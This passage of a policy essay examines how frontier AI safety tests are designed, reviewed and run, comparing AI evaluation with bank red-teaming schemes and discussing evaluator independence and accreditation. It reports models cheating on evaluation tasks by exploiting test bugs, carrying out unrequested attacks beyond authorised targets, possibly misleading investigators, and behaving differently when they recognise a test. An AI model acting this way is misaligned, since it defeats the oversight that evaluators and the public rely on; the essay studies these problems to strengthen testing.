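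Under the Code, companies should also use qualified outside evaluators alongside their own staff. A company may do without them if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. Nobody accredits them, so the company decides whether they meet these criteria, and the AI Office can challenge that decision later.

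The AI Office can also test a model itself. The AI Act allows this when a company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or when the office wants to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It would then control the scenario, but these powers are meant for investigating particular models, not for reviewing every scenario in advance. The EU also plans to build the capacity to test frontier models, which should reduce its dependence on companies and hired experts.

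Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' CAISI choose the scenarios for their own tests. They can get intelligence about attackers from other parts of government, which makes them the best existing example of the argument from secret knowledge. But they test models by agreement with the developers, and they don't approve the scenarios that companies and private evaluators use, which they influence mainly through published guidance. Even their own tests sometimes depend partly on the developer. For example, the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with malicious requests that OpenAI supplied.

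Two American proposals would give the government a larger role. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, has proposed that the government define the areas of risk and private evaluators build the tests. Scale has a commercial interest in this arrangement because it would be well placed to sell those tests. The proposal would stop evaluators from ignoring a whole area of risk, but it wouldn't prevent most bad scenarios. If the government named biological weapons as an area, the virologists with several hundred textbook questions could still claim to have covered it.

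Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has called for mandatory government review. This would address the main weakness of CAISI's position, that developers can decline to take part. Whether it would also be a central review of the scenarios depends on what the reviewers examined. If they saw only test results, they would learn that a model had failed to help a gang, but not how skilled the gang was assumed to be.

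As of late 2026, no AI scheme in force appears to let a public authority approve a scenario before a private tester uses it, a power that bank regulators have. The FRONTIER Act would come closest, since it would require official approval of an IVO's methods, though not of its individual scenarios.

### Dividing the work between government and private testers

A public authority can do part of the work and leave the rest to others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four ways to divide the work of developing a test. Its many authors include staff of the British institute, Apollo Research and SecureBio.

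| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute alone | Independence; security; access to classified information | Expensive; does little to help private evaluators develop |
| A government institute with hired experts | Specialist knowledge; classified information; easy oversight | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| Outside organisations with grants from government or AI companies | Several teams can try different methods and repeat each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
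| The AI company | Expertise; low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

To choose between them, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is able to develop a particular test and then who is most suitable. They announce nine criteria for this but set out eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently someone needs the test
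- how far the developer's interests match the public's interest in preventing the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires
- how much it costs
- what technical skills it takes
- how easily a public body could check that somebody else's test works.

Applying these criteria, they argue that a government institute should itself develop a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because this may require classified information and deep access to the model. For tests of how much a model helps people by explaining information that is already public, they recommend that the government fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can check. They recommend the same for tests of cyber misuse that need no special access.

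Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances. Much biological testing concerns ordinary laboratory skills, such as finding out why an experiment failed, and requires no secret information. This weakens the argument for central control of the tests more than the argument for central control of the scenarios. Anyone with the right training can test whether a model helps a beginner rescue a dying cell culture, but it might take an intelligence agency to know that a real group gave up on a weapon because its cultures kept dying.

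In the bank schemes, private companies draft the scenarios and a public authority approves them. None of the four approaches quite matches this. The closest is Thurnherr and colleagues' suggestion that a government institute might negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. The institute would see the contracts and could ask whether the tests covered the right risks. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest official guidance on which tests to develop, but caution that overconfident guidance could discourage evaluators from trying anything else.

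### How far the comparison with banks holds

A bank test targets one real bank. The intelligence provider can find its leaked passwords, and the red team can attack its actual systems to learn how well it defends itself. A dangerous AI model is usually the attacker's tool, and the target could be any of thousands of manufacturers, hospitals or power companies. Someone therefore has to invent a typical target and assume how well it defends itself, and that assumption can determine the result before the test begins.

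Bank regulators also have a record of past attacks. If a bank says that no criminal would bribe its staff, the regulator can point to a gang that did. An AI authority could do the same for many cyber scenarios, where bank-style review would probably work best. But very few groups have tried to make biological weapons, and the record of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes is short, even after the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the most serious AI scenarios would count as scenario-X under the ECB's rules, which allow one such scenario in three. An authority would have to approve them on judgement, without the evidence that makes a bank regulator's approval useful.

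The emphasis on known attackers could even do harm. The Bank of England wants scenarios to focus on what is probable, not on everything theoretically possible. That makes sense for a bank, which faces many attacks and can recover from most. But a catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year may still be the main reason to test an AI model. An authority that copied the bank rules too closely would reject some of the most important scenarios.

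The bank schemes' order of work is easier to apply to AI evaluation. In those schemes, one company describes the threat, a different team carries out the attack, and the authority examines the scenario before the attack begins. AI evaluators often do the first two jobs themselves, so they don't have to convince anyone outside the team that a scenario makes sense before the results come in. Separating the jobs would cost more, but it doesn't require a single target or a known attacker.

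TIBER-EU's separate approval of the attack plan would be even more useful in AI testing. A bank's red team can carry out a scenario more or less as written. AI testers have to replace it with a proxy task, such as breaking into a practice network, which can be a poor substitute even when the scenario is sound. An AI authority would therefore need to approve the scenario, the proxy task and the score that counts as alarming.

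AI testers could adopt leg-ups with little change. If a model fails to gain administrator control of the practice network, the testers can give it that control and see whether it can reach the backups and lock the files. This would show whether the model could help a gang that had bought its passwords elsewhere. Leg-ups give some protection against a badly chosen bottleneck, and evaluators could use them now without a regulator.

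Central review suits AI better than banking in one respect. A scenario about one bank's payment system is of little use to another bank, so every test needs new intelligence and approval. But a scenario about a gang and a manufacturer applies equally to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so an authority could spend months on it and share the cost across every developer. It is less clear whether approval would make such scenarios better, whether they could stay secret with so many users, and how often the authority would have to replace them.

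Mutual recognition should also work for AI, because the same few developers sell the same models in many countries. If British, American and European authorities accepted tests based on a scenario that one of them had approved, a developer would not have to repeat similar tests for each government. The authorities would first have to agree on which attackers to worry about, and they may be reluctant to share the intelligence behind their views.

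Bank regulators also had the advantage of already supervising the banks, which good design cannot replace. A bank that resisted a test would still have to deal with the same regulator on other matters. An AI authority without comparable powers could review scenarios only from companies that chose to submit them, and a company that benefited from a mild scenario would have the least reason to submit it.

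## Does central review make the scenarios better tests?

Central review would probably make the tasks and the scoring more reliable. There is much less evidence that it would improve the choice of threats. A test built on a threat scenario is a good one if it meets four criteria:

- The scenario is realistic, so the attacker, target and steps could plausibly occur.
- The task measures the ability that the scenario requires.
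- The scoring is right, so a pass means that the model has the ability and a fail means that it doesn't.
- Another competent evaluator would get about the same result.

Review helps only if the reviewer can find the kind of fault the test has. For example, the virologists' several hundred textbook questions would meet the last two criteria but fail the second.

### What a reviewer could check

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is addressed to evaluators, but a reviewer could use much of it as a checklist.

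To show that their tasks are relevant, evaluators should define exactly what they are measuring, explain why the tasks measure it, and state what the test leaves out. If the ability has several parts, evaluators should measure each one separately. In the invented case of the gang and the manufacturer, taking control of the practice network might require finding a weakness and writing a program to exploit it. If the model failed, a single score wouldn't show which step it couldn't do.

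Evaluators should check the scoring by reading transcripts of the model's work, particularly the failures. The model may have failed because it misunderstood the instructions, or passed because it found a solution file left in the test environment. If another AI model does the marking, evaluators should compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample.

To make results repeatable, the network recommends attempting each task several times, keeping full logs, and recording the model version and settings. It also warns against adjusting prompts on the tasks used for the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustment and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

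A reviewer could do nearly all of this without knowing anything about criminals. The guidance covers realism in much less detail. It tells evaluators to draw on threat models and specialists when a test measures the danger only indirectly, but it doesn't explain how to tell a good threat model from a bad one. It also doesn't cover building new tests, red-teaming, AI agents' performance on long tasks, or trials of human uplift. The omitted areas include the tests that come closest to a real scenario. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will focus on agents next.

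A reviewer can examine the definition, the tasks and the scoring rule before anyone runs the test, but not the transcripts and logs, which don't exist yet.

### Benchmarks that passed review and were still wrong

Reviewers of published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, have found a surprising number of errors in them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After people had checked these, the final figure was higher. The June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed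 12, together 42% of the set (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software, has a similar history. Automated tests check whether a model's repair works. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that one of its models had not reliably solved. At least 59.4% of them were flawed. In one, the tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

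OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a good model kept failing them, so they were not a random sample. But even if the other 362 were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's 731 public tasks are broken. A review done mainly by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks. Human engineers who examined the same suspicious tasks counted 249. The engineers were much more likely to say that a task's tests were too lenient and would accept an incomplete repair.

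In a safety test, overly strict scoring is usually worse than overly lenient scoring because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Lenient scoring is more likely to cause a false alarm, which someone will probably investigate.

These audits are stronger evidence for reviewing tasks and scoring than for approving threat scenarios. All three benchmarks measure ability, none includes an attacker, and the audits came after release. A reviewer can also work out the right answer to a mathematics problem, but nobody can work out whether a gang would spend two months on one manufacturer.

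Past reviews of AI benchmarks do not clearly support central review. Epoch corrected its own benchmark, and OpenAI audited one it had created and another it only used. For two of the benchmarks, experts had checked every task before release and missed many of the faults. The later reviewers of the programming tasks had an advantage because they could see what capable models had tried and where good work was failing. An authority that approved a test once, before anyone had used it, would lack that advantage, as the earlier reviewers did.

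### How the scoring rule decides a finding

A test with sound tasks can still give very different answers depending on how evaluators count the results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task, in human working hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, as it had done for GPT-5.4. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking the rules of the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

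| How METR counts the cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks either below it or far above it, depending on which figure is used. All the high figures are unreliable because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

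A central reviewer could fix the rule in advance and apply it to every company. That would help, because nobody could then pick the most convenient of the three numbers. But the right rule depends on the scenario. If the model takes over the practice network through a bug in the testing software, the attempt should count as a failure, because no manufacturer has that bug. If the model instead finds an administrator's password that the testers carelessly left in a file, the attempt should count as a success, because real companies make the same mistake and the gang could exploit it. A blanket rule against unintended solutions would hide the kind of help the scenario is about. The reviewer would have to write a rule for each scenario, and someone would still have to read the transcripts.

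Evaluators also need to say which score would count as alarming. Anthropic did not make this clear in its biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, but complains that the company never made clear what higher number would have shown that it had. A reviewer could have required Anthropic to specify that number before the exercise began.

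Two evaluators can get different results even when they use the same questions and scoring rule. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath, while the same model solved 11% in Epoch's own setup. The case is old, but evaluators still use different harnesses. An authority could require the same harness for every test, but this might underestimate some models. As a sensible middle course, the network advises evaluators to always score answers in the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts and settings when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

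### One list, one blind spot

Critics of central review have a strong argument that a single authority could pass its blind spots on to every company's tests. The same could happen if every IVO hired the same team of biologists.

Several independent evaluators could be less likely to miss a threat than one more careful authority. Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain route to a cyberattack. If three of them test the same model independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A single authority a third as likely as each evaluator to overlook it would still do so 10% of the time.

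The critics are right only where several evaluators with different ideas test each model, which is not yet normal. Everyone may also share some blind spots. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a model trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human would, in which case neither the authority nor the three evaluators would have listed it.

The choice of scenario can change which model looks less likely to go beyond its authorised targets, as two tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will do this when it faces a difficult or impossible task. Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The Next Web's September 2026 report *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the AI Security Institute's results for a different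 scenario. In that scenario, a version of Astra without its cyber filters carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

Developers may also train their models on the listed scenarios, sometimes without meaning to. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from public software that many companies use as training data. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact task details for at least some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on memorized release notes for the fix.

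A company that knew the approved scenarios could do the same thing deliberately. It might train its model to refuse the gang's requests as worded in the test and do little about other ways of asking. Nobody should object if the training made the model refuse such gangs in general, but the approved test can't show whether it did.

A reasonable response to both problems is to combine a small shared core of scenarios with others that each evaluator chooses, much as the EU's bank tests leave room for one speculative attack. Evaluators could use the core to compare models and to check whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. Their own scenarios would help show whether the core is missing something, but couldn't be used to rank companies, since each evaluator would be testing something different.

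Comparing a model's results on the core and on evaluators' own scenarios could also help show whether the developer had trained it to pass the core. That might well have happened if the model refused 95% of the gang's requests in the core but only 60% of similar requests in an evaluator's own scenario. The authority could check the evaluators' own scenarios for scoring faults after the tests, without approving the threats in advance.

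There is no good evidence on how to divide the time between the core and the evaluators' own part. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, and an evaluator with so little time could easily spend all of it on the core unless the rules reserved some for its own part.

### Secret or public scenarios

An authority that approves a scenario must also decide who may see it. Publishing the scenario lets critics find mistakes and other evaluators repeat the test, but it can also give attackers dangerous detail and developers the answers. In a paper summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible about purpose and methods, but would withhold material such as biological and cyber datasets and ways of getting past safeguards.

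SWE-bench Verified was public, and its solutions leaked into the models' training. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, which protects the rest but leaves outsiders unable to check them. Neither approach led to a quick correction, because the major audit of each benchmark came about a year and a half after release.

Developers can also have access to test material that is kept secret from the public. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath questions, and Besiroglu and colleagues disclose that it has access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was to hold back. A public authority wouldn't need a developer's money to write its scenarios, but it would have to keep them private even when evaluators ran them on the developer's servers.

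For most cyber scenarios, the authority could publish the description of the attacker, the scoring rule and a few old tasks, and keep the current tasks secret. Outside specialists could inspect everything and publish any disagreement in general terms. Biological scenarios are harder because the list of steps may itself be dangerous. If only the people who approved such a scenario can see it, the authority should bring in new reviewers regularly, since nobody else could find any mistakes.

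### Models that recognise the test

In tests of behaviour, realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may act differently than it would in real use.

Models now recognise that they are being tested much more often than they used to. In September 2025, researchers reported that the recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run, which now looks low. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. These scores are closer to an upper limit than to normal behaviour, because the models were asked directly whether something was a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*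 (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested behave much the same anyway. Some newer results suggest otherwise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, done in only a couple of days, in which Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on one task fell from 34% to 7% when it was told that it was in a benchmark. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version.

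Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, found signs that recognising the test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did little to estimate whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap because readers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction.

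The most recent evidence suggests that tests can make models look worse than they are in real use, which is the less expected error. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that models' recognition of tests grows with each generation. It also describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, and they often seem to have misjudged its purpose. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The real cases were only an approximate match for the test, but the study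 at least measures the difference between test and real behaviour, which cheema says Anthropic left out.

A reviewer could use a tool like the one Li and colleagues released to check how easily models recognise a proposed test, and send back the tests they recognise most easily. If models still recognise the remaining tests too often, the evaluator may have to report that the results are inconclusive. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one third-party evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. An authority that requires a finding on every approved scenario should accept "inconclusive" as a finding.

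### A study that could settle the question

Nobody appears to have compared centrally reviewed AI threat scenarios with unreviewed ones. To do so, researchers could collect draft scenarios from many evaluators and randomly assign each one to review by a central body, review by a rival evaluator, or no review. Experts who didn't know how each scenario had been reviewed would judge its realism and look for faults in its task and scoring. A second team would rerun each test to see whether it got the same result.

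The group with the rival evaluator is essential. If review by a rival evaluator worked as well as central review, there would be a strong case for review but a much weaker one for a central authority.

Such a study might need more scenarios than the field can supply. If review cut the share of faulty scenarios from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 80 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer scenarios if they showed experts the versions of each one from before and after review, in random order, and asked which is better. But the experts might guess from the polish of the text which version came later.

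Expert judges may also share the reviewers' blind spots, so the researchers should compare the scenarios with later events where they can. For ransomware, they could check whether gangs that used AI got help from it at the step the scenario predicted. For a model's behaviour, they could compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Biological attacks are too rare for this, so expert judgement would remain the main evidence about the scenarios where a mistake could do the most harm.

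## Can accreditation secure independence, competence and safe conduct?

A good scenario is wasted if the evaluator plays down the result, lacks the skill to run the test, or loses control of the model during it. Accreditation could help with all three problems, but not equally. An accreditor can test most of an evaluator's skills directly. It can also make evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, but even after full disclosure they still depend on the company to invite them back. In 2026, both private and government testers failed to keep models within the limits of a test.

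### How a finding can bend without fraud

In October 2026, Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who worked on both of the state's audit laws, has heard similar accounts from other evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

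An evaluator's wish to be hired again can affect a report even if nobody lies. Suppose a model takes control of a practice network in 3 of 20 attempts. The evaluator can truthfully write either that it usually failed or that it sometimes succeeded. With two days left, the team can investigate the three successes or finish the other tasks on its list. An evaluator who wants more work will probably find good reasons to choose the milder wording and the less awkward task.

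This problem is worse when the company that pays the evaluator also chooses it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, points to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Shopping distorts results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an AI system poses a real danger, and each of five evaluators independently has a 20% chance of missing it. A company that hired one at random would get a wrongly reassuring report 20% of the time. If it could consult all five and keep the most favourable report, that report would be wrongly reassuring 67% of the time.

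Company auditors have a similar record. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie add that such incentives bias auditors' findings towards what management wants, and that scrutiny can weaken even without outright fraud.

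Job moves between AI companies and evaluators are harder to avoid because the companies employ many of the people who know how to test models. Someone who leaves a company for an evaluator may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell. Other evaluator staff may hope to work for the company they are testing.

### METR's money and OpenAI's credits

METR has roughly $71 million in funding commitments, so it is much less likely than a small evaluator to need any one contract. It still relies on developers for access to models and for free tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it both.

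The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how far this reliance can go. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

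The credits came to less than 1% of METR's commitments, so METR could probably have paid for them itself. But paying would not have given it access to OpenAI's records. Using another company's model to read the records would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's model access to its internal files.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a developer's credits as only partly so, because the developer can withdraw them. In the 12 African evaluation projects it covers, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. Those projects were mostly shorter of resources than METR is, but METR also depends on access that someone else can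 end.

An evaluator that depends on a developer can still criticize it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the size, questions and framing of a survey that Anthropic cited, and thought the argument overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up AI research. The criticism doesn't seem to have ended the relationship, since METR published another assessment of Anthropic in November.

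This is good evidence that a well-funded evaluator can criticise a company in public and keep working with it. It is weaker evidence about soft pressure in general, because outsiders can't see which questions an evaluator decided not to pursue. A small evaluator with one large client might also behave quite differently.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on company staff as well as company records. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to a spokesperson quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators.

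Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed his account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The public statements don't settle which account of the dismissals is right, and both could be partly true. An employee might break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. To prevent such disputes, a contract would have to state what staff may tell evaluators without asking first.

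Accrediting evaluators would do nothing about this, because an accreditor has no authority over how a developer treats its employees. The California panel that reported in November recommended a more relevant measure, extending the state's AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Even then, current employees would not know whether the law protected them when they talked to a licensed auditor, unless the Legislature said so explicitly.

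### AEF-1's conflict rules and their critic

Most evaluators' written policies address conflicts of interest through disclosure. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, to December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR's staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators have therefore largely written their own conflict-of-interest rules.

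The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are too close to the industry to set such rules. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a chain in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all of them. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He suggests imagining the same chain linking oil companies to an environmental inspector.

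The comparison is fair as far as public trust goes, but it is less useful for predicting which way the findings would lean. Many of the charities in question fund AI safety work because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator who wanted to please them might exaggerate a danger instead of hiding it. An accreditor would have to look for both kinds of bias.

People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and, on 3 December, published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), in which he makes five criticisms.

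His strongest point is that AEF-1's checklist misses past and prospective jobs. It covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last week or has an offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which METR answered no to this question although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is his source, but the checklist hadn't required it to.

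He is also right that AEF-1's ban on financial or organisational control applies only to the developer of the system under test. A rival could control the evaluator, and the standard would only require disclosure of any shares the rival held. His example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum is stricter and says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, though this would probably still allow a minority stake.

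The third criticism, that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, is only partly fair. AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. An honest reading of that requirement would cover shares in the company owned by an evaluator's sister. Bak-Coleman's narrower claim, that no specific prompt on the checklist would catch such a case, matters because people are bad at noticing their own conflicts.

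His last two criticisms are that AEF-1 can't address the incentive created by future access and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general requirement could be read to cover a donor's stake, but an explicit question would be better. Disclosure does little to address the incentive of future access, because nearly every evaluator could truthfully state that it hopes to be invited back.

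Nobody from the Forum appears to have publicly answered the second post. An accreditor could easily close most of the gaps the post identifies with a look-back period, a question about job negotiations, and a rule that covers competitors. It could just as easily adopt two existing proposals. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as financial auditing firms must. Evaluators' dependence on access needs a different remedy from these rules.

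### Who should pay, and who should choose

Reformers want to change who pays evaluators, who picks them and who checks their work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) breaks the question of who pays into further questions, including how to collect the money and how to distribute it.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million a company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and consider it comparable to what large American companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Siegel-Singh also favours pooling, with governments contributing, and Anthropic has endorsed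 the idea.

Pooling companies' contributions in a fund would break the direct link between a company's satisfaction and an evaluator's fee. But if the contributions were voluntary, companies could threaten to leave, and the soft pressure would fall on the fund instead. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal makes this more likely, because they want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money. A compulsory levy would solve the problem, but only a government could impose one. The California panel suggested a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors, but the money would fund a public computing service, not the auditors.

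The fund would also have to define who counts as a qualified assessor, so it would in effect become an accreditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one institution for accreditation, funding and independence. That would be simpler than three institutions, but an evaluator that annoyed the clearinghouse could lose its recognition and its income at the same time, so accreditation and funding decisions should at least rest with different people.

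Having the state assign evaluators deals with shopping more directly. The California panel recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider having officials assign evaluations. In the example of the five honest evaluators, random assignment would bring the chance of a wrongly reassuring report back down from 67% to 20%. An evaluator's next job would also no longer depend on whether the last company liked its report.

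An unwilling company could still hinder an assigned evaluator by answering slowly and providing as little as possible. Assigned evaluators therefore need a legal right of access, like the one in the federal FRONTIER Act. Assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from, and very few can test for biological weapons. After excluding everyone who recently worked for the company or wants to, officials might have one or two evaluators left to draw from for such a test.

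The remaining proposal is to inspect the auditors themselves, as Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" would. That body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to examine audit firms' work and punish them where necessary. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of audit quality.

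Such a body could look for soft pressure directly. Its inspectors could compare the first drafts and published versions of a random sample of evaluation reports. They could also read the correspondence with the developer and ask why the team dropped a worrying result. In the practice network example, they would find the three successes in the logs and see that nobody had followed them up. An evaluator who knew that inspectors might later read the file would have a reason to investigate those successes, regardless of who was paying.

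Inspectors could examine evaluators' files only if the evaluators' contracts allowed it. The inspectors would come from the same small field, and some would hope to work for an evaluator or a developer one day, so they would need cooling-off periods too. But their position would be easier than the evaluators' because they wouldn't need a company's invitation.

Inspection seems the most valuable of the three remedies because it is the only one that examines how soft pressure affects a report. It works best alongside assignment or pooled funding, since an inspector who finds a softened report can punish the evaluator but can't stop the company from looking for another.

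### What an accreditor could test

Competence is easier to examine than independence. An accreditor can watch people work, set them problems and check the answers. It should assess competence separately for each kind of test, because someone who can break into a network may know nothing about culturing a virus. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialties. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the same question, so EU officials are also considering what qualifications to expect.

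Examinations can cover basic domain knowledge, as they do for the people who carry out simulated attacks on banks in CBEST tests. In a harder exercise, applicants would try to find several faults in a threat scenario, such as a step that attackers no longer need.

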